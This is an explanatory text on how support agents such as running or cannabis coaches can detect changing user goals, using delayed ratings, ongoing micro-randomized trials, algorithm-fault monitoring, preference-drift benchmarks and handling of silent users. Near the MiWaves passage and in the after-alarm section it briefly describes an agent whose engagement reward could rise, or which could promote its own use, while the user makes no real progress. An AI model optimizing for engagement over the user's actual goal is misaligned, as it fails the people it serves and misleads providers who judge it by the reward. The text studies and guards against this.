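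The best question also depends on the kind of change. *CAPTURE* (2026), a test of language-model agents, includes four patterns in its simulated histories. In an abrupt change, a single event, such as a knee injury, leads John to replace his old preference, and a yes-or-no question is enough to detect it. A gradual change spreads over three to five pieces of evidence. John might keep answering "yes" while his interest fades, so asking him to rate how much the goal matters to him could reveal the change sooner. In a recurring change, the user alternates between two preferences, such as running in summer and swimming in winter, and the agent should keep both on file. In the fourth pattern, the user seems to change but has different preferences for different settings. John may run at home and use the gym when he travels, and both preferences remain valid.

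### Ratings given again later

A user can also rate advice twice, once when it arrives and again after trying it. People can tell immediately whether a training plan is clear and friendly, but they have to follow it to find out whether it works, so flattery should influence the second rating less.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tested this idea with BITE, a browser extension that collects both ratings. When someone talks to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, a language model checks whether the conversation concerns one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or fitness. If it does, a pop-up asks the person to rate the conversation. BITE then looks for a related message among the emails the person opens in Gmail, such as a hotel booking after a chat about a holiday. The email triggers a second rating if it is on the same topic and its wording overlaps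 enough with the conversation:

overlap = words found in both texts ÷ words found in either text

The overlap has to exceed 0.5. Two texts with 100 distinct words each would need to share at least 67 of them (67 ÷ 133 = 0.504), so BITE probably misses many related emails.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, mostly about homework, and 71 of them received both ratings. The second rating came an average of 44 hours after the first.

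| What people rated (five-point scale) | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

Every average moved in the unfavourable direction, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the counts. If the ratings were independent, 29 falls and no rises would almost never happen by chance, yet the p-value for clarity is 0.068, so the test probably compared people rather than single ratings. That is the right way to treat repeated ratings from the same person, but it leaves at most eight data points. Only the result for trust is statistically significant, and five independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 23% of the time.

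The study also had no group that rated the same advice twice without acting on it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight or just being asked could have changed people's judgements. One participant said the repeated questions had made her more aware of how readily the model affirmed her.

The interviews are better evidence that experience mattered. One participant relied on ChatGPT when he or she confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy was no longer in force. Another raised his ratings after reading several papers on the subject. In daily check-ins, participants' agreement with the models and willingness to act on the advice stayed high, so a provider that measured only those could have missed the fall in trust.

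BITE measured opinions of single conversations over about two days, not changes in goals over months. A support agent could use the same method to check whether its suggestions still suit the user, for example by asking John on Wednesday about Monday's training session.

Linking advice to later events can reduce privacy. BITE stores a record of the websites a person visits on that person's own computer. At the second rating, it asks permission to share only the relevant part of the record from the time between the conversation and the email. Most participants were comfortable with this, but three wanted finer control, such as approving individual pages. Local processing can also be less accurate. On 200 test conversations, the locally run model identified the topic correctly 77% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-4o mini, which runs on OpenAI's servers. A support agent already has a record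 of when it gave the advice, so it can avoid most of this problem by asking about the result a day or two later, without reading anyone's email.

### Continued randomization

Micro-randomized trials end after some weeks or months, but an agent could keep a small one running for as long as someone uses it. At a few randomly chosen decision points, it would hold back a prompt it would otherwise have sent. Comparing outcomes with and without a prompt would show how much the prompts still help.

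Suppose the agent suggests short walks. It has five decision points a day, or 140 in four weeks, and sends a prompt at a random half of them. In his first four weeks, John walks after 40% of the 70 prompts and at 20% of the 70 moments without one. The effect is 0.20, with a standard error of:

√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 70 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 70) = 0.076

Some months later, the agent compares another four weeks.

| Period | Walks with a prompt | Walks without a prompt | Effect | Standard error |
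|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four weeks | 40% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.076 |
| Four later weeks | 28% | 20% | 0.08 | 0.072 |
| Change | | | −0.12 | 0.104 |

The prompts seem to have lost more than half their effect, but the drop is only 1.15 times its standard error. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.32 to 0.08, so the prompts could have lost all their effect or become slightly more useful. If the true drop were 0.12, a test on this much data would detect it only about 21% of the time.

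To detect a change of 0.12 with 80% probability, the standard error would have to fall from 0.104 to 0.12 ÷ 2.8 = 0.043. That takes about six times as much data, because (0.104 ÷ 0.043)² is about 6. The agent could compare periods of 24 weeks instead of four, but John might give up long before the comparison was complete. It could instead pool data from about six similar users. This is faster, but it only shows whether prompts have become less effective for the group. If only John has changed, the other five users' data will mask the change.

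The calculation assumes that outcomes at different decision points are independent. Randomization protects against some violations of this assumption, since a week of bad weather lowers John's walking both with and without prompts. But if his responsiveness comes in streaks, so that he ignores every prompt in a busy week, 70 prompts give the agent less information than 70 independent ones would, and the true standard error is larger than 0.076. The two periods also need similar prompting schedules, because the effect of a prompt depends on the ones before it.

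Holding back half of all prompts is a lot for an agent that people rely on. If the agent held back only 10%, it would have 14 unprompted moments in four weeks. Detecting the same drop would then take about 14 times the original four weeks of data in each period, rather than six times. Continuing to randomize a small share of prompts therefore suits a provider with many users, which could learn within a month that a new version's prompts work less well than the old ones. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) gives sample-size calculations for yes-or-no outcomes like this one when there are several types of prompt.

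A learning algorithm complicates the analysis because it keeps changing the probability that a user gets a prompt. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* explains that Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, kept these probabilities away from 0 and 1 and recorded each one, partly so that researchers could estimate effects afterwards. *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data* (2022) provides a method for estimating excursion effects from such data. Oralytics also learned from all users' data together, so one person's brushing affected how often others got prompts, and different users' data were therefore not independent.

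Randomization works best when the agent also asks questions. In the example, John's walking without prompts stayed at 20%, so there is no sign that a habit had replaced them. He may have stopped noticing the prompts or stopped wanting to walk, and the agent could use a goal check to find out which. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes the ADAPT trial of HeartSteps, which collects both kinds of data from cardiac rehabilitation patients. For about three months, the app randomizes whether to send an activity suggestion twice a day, with probability 0.5, and sends daily and weekly questionnaires.

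### Monitoring the learning algorithm

Software faults can also make support go wrong. In their guidelines for monitoring learning algorithms, Trella and colleagues sort problems by severity. Red problems, such as sending someone an unreasonable number of prompts, harm people's experience or spoil the data and need fixing at once. Yellow problems stop the algorithm from learning or from using current information to choose prompts. Green problems only need to be recorded, so that analysts can allow for them later. The guidelines also call for fallback methods, which the team chooses in advance and the software follows when something fails.

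An earlier version of the guidelines, *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail on what went wrong in Oralytics and in MiWaves, the cannabis programme. The team's report on the deployed Oralytics algorithm gives the number of people each fault affected.

| Fault | Extent | Response |
|---|---|---|
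| Oralytics: the learning service crashed | Twice, for two days each; 23 people, then 24 | Phones followed their saved schedules until the team restarted the service |
| Oralytics: the algorithm lost its database connection | Three times; one, one and five people | The software gave each decision point a 50% chance of a prompt |
| Oralytics: the algorithm made too many data requests as more people joined | One person, for six days | The algorithm left those days out of its learning, and the team made the requests more efficient |
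| Oralytics: the control software sent out blank schedules | An unstated number of people | Staff noticed how few people had prompts, and the team fixed it the next business day |
| MiWaves: the cloud computer ran short of memory | Twice | The team added memory and an automatic warning, which later went off once |
| MiWaves: people changed time zone and missed a self-report, leaving no data | Under 3% of decision points | The algorithm left those points out of its learning |

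Fallbacks kept most of these faults from leaving people without support. The blank schedules did leave some people without prompts, but the team classed that fault as green because the algorithm itself was working correctly. It makes no difference to users which component failed, so providers should rank faults by their effect on users.

Staff checked for red problems by hand in Oralytics, while software did so in MiWaves. Neither check found an unreasonable number of prompts, but such checks would miss a stale goal. Trella and colleagues count only technical faults as learning failures, not changes in the data the algorithm learns from.

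The reward can also hide the problem. In MiWaves, the reward was based on people's engagement with the app and its prompts, not on a reduction in cannabis use, so it could have risen when someone used the app more without cutting down. A provider could add an alert for periods when the reward rises while progress or endorsement falls. Trella and colleagues also expect language models to need new kinds of monitoring, because these models can respond differently to the same input.

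### Testing agents against changing preferences

Before releasing an update, a provider can test whether the agent follows a change of preference. A useful test has to distinguish an agent that forgets preferences from one that remembers them but doesn't update them. HorizonBench, the test by Li and colleagues described earlier, does this by including both changed and unchanged preferences. A model that forgets should do equally badly on both, while one that doesn't update should keep choosing the old preference after it has changed.

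The problem persisted even when the evidence was recent. In a version with shorter histories, where the user had expressed the preference within the past 14 days, 47.7% of wrong answers about changed preferences matched the old preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. For 60 questions, three human annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the life event, and the majority picked the intended new preference 86.7% of the time. Their task was easier than searching six months of chat, but the result suggests that most of the changes were reasonable to infer.

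In real use, signs that a user's preferences have changed are often scattered, so *VitaBench 2.0* spreads them through the user's history. A new preference appears as repeated attempts or growing interest, and an abandoned one as fading interest or a refusal.

An agent also has to resist changes that aren't real. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested models on 2,400 histories covering health, politics, values and product preferences. Models that personalized heavily were poor at resisting drift, while models that kept closely to the facts missed real changes of mind. A provider should therefore score resisting drift and recognizing real changes separately, because a coach that abandons John's goal after one tired evening could get the same combined score as one that never lets him change it.

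Simulated users have limits as judges. In *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Kaur, Dammu and colleagues, 2025), a shopping assistant served 120 simulated customers over two sessions. GPT-4o mini played the customers and also rated the recommendations, giving them an average of 4.63 out of 5 for relevance in the first session and 4.45 in the second. But when one customer, a retired man, asked for magnesium supplements to help with leg cramps and sleep, the assistant also offered him a keyboard-shortcut sticker because of his earlier interest in electronics. The average scores don't reveal mistakes like this. Such tests can show whether an agent keeps up with the changes in users that designers wrote into them, but not how often real users change in those ways.

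### When users go silent

All of these methods work worst for people who stop responding. Suppose half of an agent's users still want their original goal and half have moved on. If 90% of the first group and 30% of the second answer the monthly check, 75% of the answers will be "yes", although only 50% of users still want the goal. Of every 40 people who don't answer in this example, 35 have moved on, so the provider should count non-responses separately instead of dropping them.

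Randomized data have the same weakness. *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects in Micro-Randomized Trials* (Yu and Qian, 2024) presents a correction for missed self-reports and unworn sensors. It uses one model of which data go missing and another of the outcomes, and it gives the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. But it requires data to be "missing at random", meaning that missing moments resemble observed ones once the analyst accounts for everything on record. This condition fails if John takes off his wristband to swim, a new habit that nobody has recorded.

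Some users who go silent leave no missing data to correct for. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), a decision point occurred only when a psychotherapy student started a practice session, so students who practised less contributed fewer decision points, and one who stopped would have contributed no more. A coach that waits for John to open it has the same problem. Its results are subject to survivor bias because they come increasingly from people who keep using it.

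### False alarms and what to do after an alarm

An agent that watches many users will raise many false alarms. Suppose it applies the four-week test from the earlier example to 1,000 users, 100 of whom have really become less responsive by 0.12. It will flag about 21 of those 100 and miss the other 79. It will also flag about 2.5% of the other 900 users, or 23 people, so more than half the alarms will be false. If the agent acted only when two signals agreed, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss even more real changes.

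The agent should therefore need little evidence to ask John a question and much more to change a goal, because an unnecessary question takes him a few seconds, while a wrongly deleted goal could leave him without support for weeks.

The first step after an alarm is to look for a technical cause, such as a wristband that has stopped sending data, a new time zone or a recent update. If there is none, the agent should send fewer prompts and start a short alignment dialogue. If John still wants to run, it can change the timing or type of help. If he has a different goal now, it should record that goal with a date so that it can schedule the next check. If he is running well without help, it can gradually reduce its support. If the agent has been promoting its own use instead of John's goal, his answers cannot fix the problem, and the designers have to change the reward.

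If John doesn't answer, the agent needs a fallback, and those used in the clinical trials would suit him badly. In Oralytics, once someone had not opened the app for two weeks, the schedule saved on their phone gave every decision point a 50% chance of a prompt, or about one prompt a day. This was reasonable in a ten-week trial that needed to keep support going through technical faults. For someone who may have given up the goal, pausing the prompts and leaving an easy way to restart them would be better.

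A pause is riskier for someone who uses an agent to drink less, because they may have relapsed. At setup, the agent could ask these users what it should do if they stop answering, and whom, if anyone, they would like it to contact.
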